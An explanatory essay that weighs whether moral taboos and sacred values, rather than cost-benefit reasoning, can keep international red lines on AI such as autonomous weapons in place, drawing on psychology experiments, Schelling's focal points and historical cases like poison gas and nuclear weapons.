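# Can moral taboos, rather than cost-benefit reasoning, sustain red lines on AI capabilities?

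## What red lines, taboos and sacred values are

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a red line is a stated limit on what an AI system may do, be used for or be able to do, and its supporters mean it to hold without exceptions. One well-known example is that no machine may decide alone to kill a person. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in a joint statement that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (Fortune, 2026). They were referring to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Once someone switches on such a weapon, sensor readings and a generalised profile of the target trigger the strike. The ICRC (2026) explains that the user cannot tell in advance exactly who or what the weapon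 will hit, or when or where.

People defend this line with two kinds of argument. The first is about harm. The ICRC lists the danger to civilians, the risk that a conflict escalates, and the difficulty of obeying the laws of war with a weapon whose targets nobody has chosen individually. The second is that handing life-and-death decisions to machines is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences. The ICRC argues elsewhere that doing so diminishes the moral agency of the user and the dignity of the person under attack. Guterres has called the weapons "morally repugnant".

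The two defences differ in how much they depend on the facts. When Semafor reported Guterres's call for a ban in July 2026, it also mentioned a roboticist who thinks machines kill more discriminately than frightened soldiers do. If the roboticist is right, the argument from harm loses much of its force and may even become an argument for the weapons, while the argument from dignity is unaffected. An objection like that, which its holder would keep even if the thing proved safe and beneficial, is consequence-insensitive.

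The same people often use both defences at once, and strong moral language does not always come with an absolute demand. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) raised the possibility that concerns about agency, responsibility and dignity rule out autonomous weapons against people altogether. The August 2026 appeal spoke of a moral red line but did not ask for a blanket ban.

Competitive pressure is the disadvantage an actor faces when it keeps a limit that a rival does not. Under this pressure, whether it matters how people defend a limit becomes a practical question. For example, an army that keeps humans in the loop may lose to one that doesn't, and a company that declines a contract may lose it to a competitor.

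### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The best-known attempt to collect such limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. It asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, and defines them as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". The campaign gives examples without endorsing any particular line, and others have drawn up their own lists. The proposed lines fall into three groups.

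A limit on uses restricts what people may do with an AI system. The *Global Call*'s examples include a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to an AI system, which would apply even if the system were fully able to do the job.

A limit on behaviour applies to the system itself, so whoever designs the system is responsible for meeting it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example that a system must never pass itself off as human, even when a user tells it to. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others contributed, has a similar rule against systems that copy themselves autonomously.

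A limit on capability concerns what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. The *Global Call* suggests prohibiting the development of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation. It lists this as a limit on behaviour, but the wording also covers capability. A system that could copy itself but never did would comply with the World Economic Forum's rule and breach this one. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report on a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, lists capabilities under a separate heading. Participants also faced the problem that ability grows by degrees, so any cut-off can look arbitrary.

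AI companies set capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which a developer (or a law) requires safeguards or a halt. The *Global Call* cites OpenAI's framework as a red line already in operation. That framework provides for a halt to development above a critical level of skill at cyberattack, but only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The rule therefore sets a condition for continuing development, perhaps a sensible one, rather than an absolute prohibition.

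The World Economic Forum piece proposes that a good red line should be clear, obviously justified and universal, meaning the same in every context and country. But its own rule against physical attacks on humans also has a possible exception, for regulated military applications, so it might not stop armies from using killer machines.

The absolute wording of a red line also reveals little about why its supporters hold it. The *Global Call* gives reasons that are mostly about outcomes (engineered pandemics, mass manipulation and loss of human control), even though "under any circumstances" sounds like a moral absolute. It recommends cooperation to governments as "the most rational form of national self-interest", so people can sign it for practical reasons without holding anything sacred.

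### Sacred values, protected values and taboos

Psychologists have studied absolute refusals for decades, mostly without AI in mind. The term "sacred value" comes from Philip Tetlock's work. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines it as a value that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods or trading it for them. Life, honour, love and justice are standard examples. A sacred value need not be religious; racial equality can be sacred to a secular liberal.

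Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced a near-equivalent term, protected value, for a value that its holder resists trading off against others, particularly economic ones. Lim and Baron give the example of a person who, asked how many animal species we should allow to die out each year and under what circumstances, answers none, under no circumstances. Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) proposes that such values express absolute rules about actions, regardless of their consequences. This would explain several otherwise odd attitudes. People with a protected value for forests tend to think destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They think they should not buy shares in a company that fells forests, even if their purchase would change nothing. They also object more to destroying a forest than to letting one be destroyed, even when the destruction is the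 same.

The two terms overlap heavily but differ in emphasis. Baron's focuses on how much of one thing a person will give up for another. Tetlock's adds a community that watches and may take offence at the mere thought of an exchange. That community reaction is what makes something a taboo, a shared prohibition so strong that people think it shameful even to consider breaking it. Fiske and Tetlock (1997) write in *Taboo Trade-offs* that "to compare is to destroy". In their example, someone who puts a money value on a friendship or a child shows by doing so that they are not a true friend or parent.

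A taboo differs from a strong preference in that people condemn even considering a trade. A collector may refuse ten offers for a painting and accept the eleventh, and nobody thinks less of the collector. But people would be appalled by a parent who sold a child at any price, and would think badly of one who even asked for time to consider an offer.

A law differs from a taboo in that courts enforce it and a legislature can amend it after openly weighing the trade-offs. Laws and taboos often forbid the same things, but not always. In one of the experiments that Tetlock and colleagues ran, American libertarian students felt hardly any outrage at a list of illegal sales that included votes and body parts. A company policy is weaker than a law, since it binds only the company that wrote it, and the company can rewrite it. The same rule, say "no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon", can be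 a law, a policy and a taboo at once. If a government repeals the law, the taboo may survive, or it may turn out that there never was a taboo.

### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Tetlock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trade-off. A routine trade-off is between ordinary goods, as when someone pays a cleaner. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. In their example, a hospital director can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when the director has one liver and two dying boys. People tend to condemn a director who hesitates over the money but respect one who agonises over which boy to save.

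The same decision can change category when it is described differently. Suppose a defence ministry wants autonomous weapons because they are cheaper than soldiers. This trades human dignity for money, and anyone who thinks the dignity sacred will find the proposal disgusting. If the ministry instead argues that the weapons will keep its own soldiers alive, the choice looks tragic because lives are at stake on both sides. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one.

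### Infinite weights and very large ones

The difference between an absolute limit and a merely strict one has a simple formal statement. Let H be the amount of violation involved in crossing a line, B the benefit of crossing it, and w the weight a person gives to the violation. A person who weighs costs and benefits crosses when

B > w × H

If w is finite, however large, a large enough benefit can outweigh wH. With w at one million and H at one, for example, the benefit must exceed one million. If w is infinite, no finite benefit is enough. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) describe a protected value in economic terms as one for which the rate at which another good can substitute for it is infinite.

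If a violation is only a risk, with probability p, its expected cost is p × w × H. This approaches zero as p does if w is finite, but if w is infinite it stays infinite at any probability above zero, so a person who gave infinite weight to life could not cross a street to pick up a large cheque. When there is an infinite weight on each side, as with the two boys and the liver, the formula gives no answer.

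Asking people whether they would ever trade away a value doesn't reliably show whether they give it infinite or finite weight. Those who give it finite weight may honestly answer "never" because they cannot think of a large enough benefit. Baron and Leshner point out that people may say nothing could justify felling a pristine rainforest without having considered a cure for malaria.

Their second experiment shows that people can mean different things when they say an act is "never" acceptable. They gave 50 people, mostly students, a list of fifteen objectionable acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or executing minors, and let them tick several answers for each. In 38% of cases, people ticked that they could not imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable. In 7%, they could imagine one but thought that it did not happen in the real world. In 9%, they thought that real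 exceptions exist but that people cannot recognise them, so it is best never to act. In 28%, they called the act unacceptable as a general rule, with exceptions if we are sure enough. Any of these people could have answered "never" on a questionnaire that offered only "never" and "sometimes". The third answer is especially interesting because it bases an exceptionless rule on consequences.

Even people who said they would accept no chance of a harm often accepted it when the risk was small enough. Baron and Leshner call such values "strong opinions, weakly held". In another of the experiments, people played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Some had said that a given harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant, was unacceptable unless there was no chance of it. They approved the wheat in 43% of such cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of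 harm was one in ten million, and in 7.5% when the chance was one in ten. If they had given the harm infinite weight, they would have refused at any probability above zero. Baron and Leshner concede that people may treat a tiny probability as zero, in which case the error is in how they handle probability. But in a further experiment, approval also varied with the number of violations, from 1 to 125, which infinite weight can't explain either.

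Behaviour doesn't settle whether someone holds a sacred value either. Tetlock and colleagues note that a community's declarations about a sacred value are expressed preferences, which its actual choices may contradict. Yet a person who feels guilty after breaking their own rule still has the rule. It is also unclear how far answers about wheat and forests carry over to decisions about war. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) notes that most research on sacred values comes from low-stakes settings, and argues that deference to these values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause.

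### Convictions and norms between states

A weapon taboo, unlike the personal convictions discussed so far, is an international norm that makes the first use of a type of weapon abhorrent, as well as unlawful or unwise. Millions of citizens can be privately horrified by a weapon while their governments build it, and a defence minister who feels no horror may still decide against using it because allies would recoil and officers would refuse. Surveys can measure personal conviction, but the evidence for a norm is in what states do, how they justify it, and how others treat a state that violates it.

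A norm between states, unlike a personal conviction, also depends on what each side expects of the other. Two rivals may each prefer that neither builds a weapon, but hold back only if each trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A conspicuous boundary, or focal point, can help because each side can expect the other to settle on it. For example, "no machine decides alone to kill" is easier to converge on than "no more than 15% autonomy". Moral horror may be what makes a boundary conspicuous, but it isn't necessary.

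Three positions on red lines for AI follow from this. The first is that a taboo will outlast a limit based on cost-benefit reasoning, because people refuse to weigh it at all, so nobody can reopen it each time the estimated costs and benefits change. The second is that taboos give way under competition, which turns the choice into one between sacred values, such as human dignity and the lives of one's own soldiers, and people then cross the line with a fairly clear conscience. The third is that a red line lasts only when each party gains from keeping it and can check that the others keep it too, regardless of how anyone feels about it.

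## The case that taboos hold where calculation fails

Defenders of taboos think a limit lasts longer when nobody is willing to recalculate it, even after a more accurate weapon appears or a war starts to go badly. Part of their case rests on experiments in which people punish those who start to weigh a sacred value against other things, and in which offers of payment can make people refuse more firmly. The rest is theory about why it can be advantageous to refuse to calculate and to draw a very simple line.

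### Punishing hesitation

The story of the hospital director, who can spend $1,000,000 on Johnny's liver transplant or on equipment and salaries, comes from an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues with 228 people. Each person read one of eight versions, which varied the kind of choice (money against a child, or one child against another), whether the director saved Johnny, and whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and took a long time. Participants then rated the decision on seven-point scales, including how immoral, unfair or disgusting it was, and the researchers combined these ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

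A director who quickly chose the child over the money scored 1.51, close to the bottom of the scale, while one who chose the child after long thought scored 3.43. The child lived and the hospital paid in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from how he reached the decision. A director who thought for a long time and then kept the money scored 5.71, the highest score, and readers were also most eager to see him fired or punished. When he had to choose which of two boys would get one liver, he was judged less harshly for deciding slowly, averaging 3.18 rather than the 4.37 he averaged when he decided quickly.

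This is good evidence for the first position because people are penalized for considering a violation, not only for committing one. An official who expects that penalty has a reason not to commission a study or call a meeting about crossing the limit. If people merely preferred the limit, the official could safely ask for the study and decide afterwards.

The disapproval also extended to bystanders. In another experiment, students from campus political groups judged ordinary sales, such as houses and legal services, and illegal ones, such as votes and the right to adopt an orphan. Average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary sales and 4.48 for the illegal ones. The more outraged students were also somewhat more willing (with modest correlations of 0.29 and 0.36) to condemn people who let such things pass, such as a student politician who wouldn't oppose funding for a group that had invited a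 speaker in favour of selling adoption rights.

Students said they were more willing to volunteer against a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights after reading the list. On a seven-point scale, liberals averaged 4.35 when the question came before the list and 5.68 when it came after, while conservatives averaged 4.48 and 5.46. Tetlock and colleagues explain this as moral cleansing, in which people feel tainted by having considered the trade and want to make up for it. They also allow that the list may have made the threat look more real.

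The penalty for hesitating seems mild. The slow director who saved Johnny scored below the midpoint of the scale, and not much above the director who agonised over two dying boys and had done nothing wrong. In the story, the slow director also finds the decision very difficult, which suggests he was seriously tempted. Readers might be kinder to someone who considered the option because it was their job. That matters for weapons, since military staffs routinely plan for things nobody intends to do.

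### Offers that backfire

Some researchers concluded from laboratory studies like these that sacred values are only "pseudosacred", and that people will give them up if offered enough in return. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this on people with a stake in a real dispute, surveying 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad.

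All the participants opposed compromise, but the researchers distinguished those who opposed it absolutely. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists, meaning they thought no benefit could justify ceding any of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% treated both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return as sacred. Around 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

Everyone then read a hypothetical peace deal that created two states. A third of them, chosen at random, read only the painful compromise. Another third read the same compromise with a material incentive added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side. These are three of the six deals:

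| Participants | Compromise | Material incentive | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces its claim to the West Bank, which it regards as sacred |
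| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally renounces its sacred claim to the West Bank |

The incentive reduced opposition among people who weren't absolutists, as an economist would predict. But it made absolutists angrier and more disgusted, and increased their support for violent opposition to the deal.

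A person who crosses a line when B > w × H comes closer to crossing it as the benefit B grows. But for the absolutists, a larger B seems to have raised w, the weight they gave to the violation. If enough citizens felt this way about a limit on AI, a government could not win their consent by pointing to larger gains, and might do better not to mention the gains.

Symbolic concessions reduced hostility when money did not. When Israel made one, the odds that an absolutist student expressed intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds that an absolutist refugee reported joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among absolutist settlers, a Palestinian concession cut intense support for a violent response to about a quarter. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would be carried out, so they probably did not work by changing the result people expected.

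These were still answers to hypothetical questions, and they measured anger and attitudes to violence, not violence itself. The $1 billion a year was also a small sum per person, under $150 for each Israeli at the time. Because it came from the enemy or a foreign power, it may also have looked like a bribe. Two of the other deals avoided these last two problems by offering a life of peace and prosperity, free of violence. Absolutists reacted badly to those deals too, which is harder to explain away.

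The symbolic concessions count against the view that a sacred value cannot move. Ginges and colleagues acknowledge that refusing money doesn't make a value infinite. People who won't compromise a sacred value for money may still do so if the other side gives up something equally sacred.

Sacred values can also favour having a technology, and nothing in the psychology favours restraint in particular. The Dish's blog post *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran, who reports that the backfire effect also appeared in Iran, over the country's right to nuclear capability. This shows that a modern technical matter with no religious origin can become sacred, which is encouraging for people who want an AI taboo. But Iranians held the right to the technology sacred. If a government persuaded its citizens that leading in AI was a matter of national honour, foreign incentives to slow down could backfire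 in the same way.

### Refusing to look

Suppose a government reconsiders a limit on AI on 20 occasions over several decades. A new minister arrives, say, or a rival tests something alarming. If each review has a 5% chance of ending with the government crossing the line, and the reviews are independent, the chance that the limit survives them all is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

A government with a 5% chance of crossing the line at each review will probably cross it within 20 reviews. If a taboo reduces that chance to 0.5%, the limit survives all 20 with probability 0.995^20, or about 90%.

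A taboo could achieve the same result by preventing most of the reviews. With a 5% risk each time but only two reviews, survival is again about 90%. This is closer to what defenders of taboos have in mind, since they claim that the question never gets onto the agenda. Competition makes a limit that people do reconsider less likely to survive. If two rivals each review it 20 times, and a crossing by either one ends it for both, it survives with probability 0.95^40, or about 13%.

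These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the reviews are independent. Many reviews go over the same facts as the one before, so a limit that survives the first will probably survive the next. Most of the danger may lie in one or two occasions. If the chance of crossing is 0.5% at each of 19 reviews and 50% in one desperate war, a limit backed by a taboo has about a 45% chance of surviving, which is not much better than the 36% for calculation.

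Fershtman, Gneezy and Hoffman (2011), in *Taboos and Identity*, offer an economic model of why someone might refuse even to consider an option they could still reject. They treat a taboo as part of a person's identity. Someone who deliberates over breaking it adds the forbidden act to their options and learns what they might privately gain from it. But deliberating carries its own penalty, because it contradicts who they take themselves to be, and the mere thought triggers punishment. *Taboos*, a working-paper version, calls taboos the social "thought police". In the model, a taboo's strength depends on how many people obey it.

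In a toy example, an official thinks there is a 5% chance that studying a forbidden weapon would reveal an advantage worth 100 units, and otherwise nothing useful. The study is therefore worth 5 units to her on average. If commissioning it would bring her shame and reputational damage equivalent to 8 units, she doesn't commission it and never finds out whether the advantage exists.

Now let that cost be 10 units multiplied by the share of her colleagues who obey the taboo. When 80% obey, the cost is 8 and she doesn't look. When only 40% obey, the cost is 4 and the study becomes worthwhile. Some of the people who look will cross the line, which lowers the cost for everyone else, so the taboo can be stable for a long time and then collapse quickly. It can also fail before any of her colleagues abandon it. If 80% still obey but a rival's progress doubles the possible advantage to 200 units,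 looking still costs her 8 but the study is now worth 10, so she commissions it.

The model explains why a taboo might outlast a calculated limit, and also how competitive pressure might break it. But it also weakens the contrast between the two, because the official in the example still weighs costs and benefits, just one stage earlier, when she decides whether to look.

Someone who cares only about consequences can make the same kind of commitment deliberately. A recovering alcoholic refuses a single drink because of what tends to follow, not because one drink does much harm. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Schelling (2005) recalls that people used this analogy of "one little drink" to argue against even the smallest nuclear weapons. A taboo also protects against the thought that this time is different. A person who adopted the rule for its results can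 drop it when breaking it seems to lead to better ones, as it often will in a crisis.

The 36% figure rests on the assumption that every crossing is a failure, but if one of those 20 reviews would have been right to lift the limit, a government under a taboo would never have found out. A defender of taboos can accept this only if mistaken crossings are much worse than mistaken refusals, or much more common. Somebody has to make that judgement about consequences at some point, even if nobody is supposed to revisit it.

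### One simple line

Rivals who don't trust each other, and may not even talk, have a further reason to prefer absolute limits. Schelling noticed that people can often coordinate without communicating. Asked to pick the same positive integer as a stranger, most choose 1. Told to meet someone in New York, many go to the clock at Grand Central Terminal at noon, according to Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*. Noon is a better time to meet than ten past eleven only because each person can expect the other to think of it.

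Schelling (1980) applies this to war in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. His example is poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War did not use on the battlefield, largely without any explicit agreement. They could have settled on another rule, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defense, and some of these rules might have been fairer. But "no gas" avoids the questions "some gas" raises about how much, where and under what circumstances, and enemies have no good way to settle those questions during a war.

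Schelling also proposes a thought experiment in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize if they all write the same one. They may restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, who may use them, or anything else. Schelling predicts that people who choose simple, all-or-nothing limits will match each other, while those who write careful compromises will match almost nobody. He reports no results, but the prediction seems plausible, since two strangers are unlikely to settle independently on a cap of three kilotons.

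Schelling's argument rests on expectations, though it is often mistaken for a moral one. He accepts that a limit may coincide with a moral distinction and that it needs something to make it stand out, but "the authority is in the expectations themselves". A small nuclear shell might do no more damage than ordinary artillery, yet it is different because each side expects the other to treat it as different. Each side holds back because a breach could destroy the limit, and they might not find another in time.

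Schelling's argument therefore only partly supports defenders of taboos. It favours "never" over "rarely" and shows how "never" could bind two enemies who share no moral community, but it doesn't show that anyone has to be horrified by the forbidden act. A government could keep to a bright line for entirely selfish reasons, as long as it expected its rival to do the same. Horror may still help by giving each side some evidence that the other intends to keep to the line.

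A line that depends on expectations is also brittle. Schelling thought the main inhibition on using nuclear weapons in a limited war might disappear the first time someone used one. He noted that a government that disliked the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons could weaken it beforehand, for example by using nuclear explosives to move large amounts of earth. A government could weaken a line on autonomous weapons in a similar way, by getting the world used to machines that fire on missiles, then on vehicles, and then on people.

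Software also offers fewer natural places to draw a line than gas did. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, but soldiers attacked by a drone may be unable to tell whether it chose its own target or a human operator did. Each side may therefore doubt that the other is keeping to the line even when it is.

### Proposals for AI

In *A case for AI taboos*, the media scholar Schneider applies the argument from weakness of will to everyday uses of AI. People who know that chatbots can dull their thinking or damage their relationships tend to believe they are careful enough to avoid this, though others can see that they aren't. Cultures deal with such temptations by forbidding more than the harm itself. Some religious traditions, for instance, feared idolatry and so banned all statues, including those nobody worshipped. Schneider thinks such rules look excessive because they are "realistic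 about the frailty of human judgment".

He tentatively suggests five taboos. People should not pass on a chatbot's raw output, or ask for more attention than they are willing to give. They should not give bots human-sounding names. They should not promote a project until at least two humans are working on it, and organisations should not require workers or students to automate what they do.

Some of these taboos are good lines by Schelling's standard, because anyone can tell whether, for example, a bot is called Emma. They are also easy to obey, and the sanction Schneider describes, mostly embarrassment, seems about strong enough. The exception is automation. Schneider says the stock market and the business press currently celebrate firms for laying off staff to pay for AI, and he wants public policy to punish those firms. So even a defender of taboos doesn't rely on shame alone when a lot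 of money is at stake.

Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (*Boston Globe*, republished by the Council on Foreign Relations) that AI companies' long policy documents invite negotiation because few people read them and violations are hard to spot. He wants every nation that develops AI models to agree to a "moral floor" that clever arguments cannot override. For example, humanity would keep ultimate authority over AI, and AI systems must not evade human oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable.

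The list is short, but short rules aren't always simple. "Do not cause harm" is only four words, but it leaves open almost everything that Schelling's enemies would need to agree on. A system that ranks patients for transplants harms those it ranks lowest. A targeting system harms people by design, but its makers will say it prevents greater harm. If people can't tell when someone has broken the rule, they will again need the lawyers whom Reif wants to keep out.

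Reif also addresses his rules to AI systems, and says that companies already include most of these rules in their models' training. But a rule in a model's training becomes a taboo only if people are disgusted by a company that leaves it out, and Reif accepts that this cultural consensus is missing.

### Whether leaders share the outrage

The experiments by Tetlock's and Ginges's teams sampled people such as students, settlers and refugees, who don't decide which weapons to build. None sampled serving generals or company executives, and there are reasons to expect them to respond differently. Generals are trained to weigh lives against other things. In Tetlock's study, the 12 libertarian students hardly minded a market in votes or organs, because they belonged to a small subculture that approves of free exchange. A defence ministry or an AI company could also be a subculture that accepts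 trade-offs outsiders consider taboo.

There is some evidence about people closer to power. The research for *Reframing Sacred Values* included interviews with leaders in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, to compare them with their constituents. Ginges and colleagues quote two political figures from 2006 who sound much like the people they surveyed. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 before any negotiation over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli air force general, wanted Hamas to recognise Israel as a Jewish state, and added, "then we can deal". Two examples prove little, and both men were describing the terms on which they would bargain.

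American nuclear policy is a clearer test. In 1953 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the moral distinction between nuclear and other weapons was false and that they should break it down. Later that year he said they had to find a way to "remove the taboo". He stayed in office, which suggests that the penalty for thinking about breaking the taboo was weak within the council. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said that using such a weapon would be "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling, who tells both stories, gives the taboo much of the credit for nobody having used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. If he is right, the taboo held even though some of the people in charge were willing to weigh breaking it.

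Experts can be more rigid than politicians. In the 1970s someone proposed generating clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts, who calculated for a living, dismiss the idea unanimously and without argument, as though the objections were too obvious to state. They gave up little by refusing, however, since there were other ways to make electricity.

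A taboo may restrain leaders who don't share the outrage behind it, if they fear people who do. In the Palestinian election of 2006, Hamas won 44% of the vote and Fatah 41%, and that narrow lead gave Hamas 57% of the seats. Ginges and colleagues cite this to show that a small shift in how people feel about compromise can decide who governs. A minister who feels nothing about autonomous weapons may still avoid them if a few percent of voters would never forgive their use. A chief executive might likewise avoid them if the company's best engineers would resign over them.

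This route works only if the people who would be outraged can find out and respond. Readers of the hospital story knew how long the director had hesitated. Voters rarely know what a weapons laboratory is considering, and in many countries they couldn't remove the government if they did. Secrecy removes much of the penalty for considering a breach, though using a weapon is harder to hide.

Leaders can also choose how to describe what they want. The director in the story had only equipment and salaries to weigh against Johnny's life, so it is easy to be outraged. A general who asks for autonomous weapons will talk about the soldiers they could save, and Tetlock's findings suggest that many people would then agree.

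## The case that taboos give way when two sacred values conflict

A general who wants a forbidden weapon needs only to argue that the taboo must be broken to save something people hold equally sacred, such as the lives of their own soldiers. The general doesn't have to persuade anyone that the taboo is silly, because people can still believe the weapon is abhorrent and treat the choice as tragic.

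How harshly people react to a forbidden act depends greatly on what it would achieve, as the hospital experiment by Tetlock and colleagues shows. Readers' wish to see the director sacked, punished or shunned averaged 4.13 out of 7 when the director agonised and kept the money, but 2.24 when the director agonised and gave the only liver to the other boy. Johnny went without his transplant in both cases. Readers' willingness to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign averaged 5.33 after reading about a director who agonised over money, and 3.87 after reading about one who agonised over the two boys.

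If fear of condemnation stops an official from reopening a red line, most of that fear should fade once colleagues accept that either choice could cost lives. People then have to decide on some other basis, such as the number of lives at stake or loyalty to their own side.

### How protected values yield

Baron and Leshner tested how firmly people hold their absolute refusals. In one experiment, 50 students judged 13 acts, such as buying clothes made by young children or building a dam that threatens many fish with extinction. They called 57% of the acts unacceptable however great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to try to imagine a benefit that would justify each act. They could in about half of these cases, but they often kept the refusal anyway, dropping only about 10% of their original refusals on average.

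A later experiment included unchallenged items for comparison. Among people challenged on half of the items, the share of absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% on the challenged items and stayed at 46% or 47% on the others. People seem to give up protected values one at a time, without becoming more relaxed about the rest. If the same is true of AI, a minister who accepts machines that fire on incoming missiles without a human decision may be as firm as ever about nuclear launch.

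People who had at first refused absolutely came up with 33 exceptions, and in 20 of these they gave up some of a thing, such as lives or species, to save more of the same thing. Earlier questions about such trades may have suggested the idea. Still, the pattern fits the view that people find it easiest to break a sacred rule for the sake of something sacred.

Another experiment set protected values against each other. People imagined being the US president and choosing between cuts to pairs of programmes, such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil rights laws. When both programmes were protected, they gave one of them priority in 53% of cases, compared with 57% when neither was. In about two thirds of the conflicts between protected programmes, they saw nothing immoral in cutting either one. So most people resolved these conflicts much as they would an ordinary budget dispute. But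 in 23% of cases they said that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% when neither programme was protected, and this belief lets people avoid giving up either value.

People also set aside protected values when the risk is small enough, as they did in the wheat experiment. A general could use this by promising that a weapon will almost never hit the wrong person. Baron and Leshner answer this well by pointing out that a policy turns a probability into a frequency. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a civilian each time an army uses it, and the army uses it 10,000 times, the chance of at least one civilian death is about 63%. Someone who would accept no civilian deaths should reject that policy, however safe each use seems.

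### Marshall and poison gas

Thomas Dolan's 2013 article *Unthinkable and Tragic* describes a case from a real war, unlike questionnaire studies, in which students lose nothing by changing their minds. In 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using poison gas against Japan. Marshall shared the taboo on chemical weapons, but with thousands of Americans dying on Okinawa and the army preparing to invade Japan's home islands, he had come to see a conflict between the taboo and his soldiers' lives.

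At a meeting on 29 May, Marshall presented the use of gas as a small breach as well as a necessary one. He argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers, which American troops were already using, and that the army could keep it away from civilians and use it only against the last pockets of resistance.

Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, opposed Marshall's proposal, and it failed. Dolan's lesson is that everyone whose agreement is needed must see the tragic choice, not just one leader. Leahy presumably cared about American lives as much as Marshall did, but he thought a blockade and bombing could defeat Japan without an invasion. If he was right, the soldiers' lives didn't depend on gas, and Marshall was simply asking to use a forbidden weapon. Leahy's position resembles that of the people who told Baron and Leshner that such choices can always be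 avoided.

A taboo is sturdier than the psychology alone suggests when several people can each block a breach. Suppose three officials must all agree, and each has a 60% chance of seeing the conflict as tragic. If they judge independently, all three will do so only 22% of the time. In practice they read the same briefings and talk to each other, so the true figure would be higher. But some decisions need only one person. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so the taboo could give way if that one leader sees the conflict as tragic.

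The case also shows that the taboo applied to gas rather than to mass killing. In August the same government dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities, before any taboo covered nuclear weapons.

### American soldiers against Iranian civilians

Since 2013 political scientists have used survey experiments to test whether the public would hold to the taboo on using nuclear weapons under similar pressure. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, found only a weak aversion among Americans. Support for a nuclear strike rose sharply when nuclear weapons were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. Even opponents of a strike seemed to be calculating, since their main worry was that it would set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That worry is a good reason for restraint, but defenders of taboos have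 in mind a refusal to calculate.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, brought in the lives of soldiers. In July 2015 a representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran attacks a US warship, Congress declares war, and the president has to choose between a march on Tehran and an air strike on an Iranian city meant to end the war. The march would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers. Different groups read about different strikes:

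| Strike | Iranian civilians killed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% preferred it to the ground war |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% preferred it; about 60% approved of it |
| Nuclear | 2 million | Fewer than half preferred it; almost 60% still approved of it |

In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino again compare the two strikes that kill 100,000 people, which differ only in the type of weapon. The word "nuclear" lowered support by 11 percentage points, so there is an aversion to the weapon itself, but it changed few people's answers. The rule against deliberately killing civilians was even weaker, since two thirds of people were ready to break it with ordinary bombs. Sagan called public support for that rule "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war", according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb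 a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

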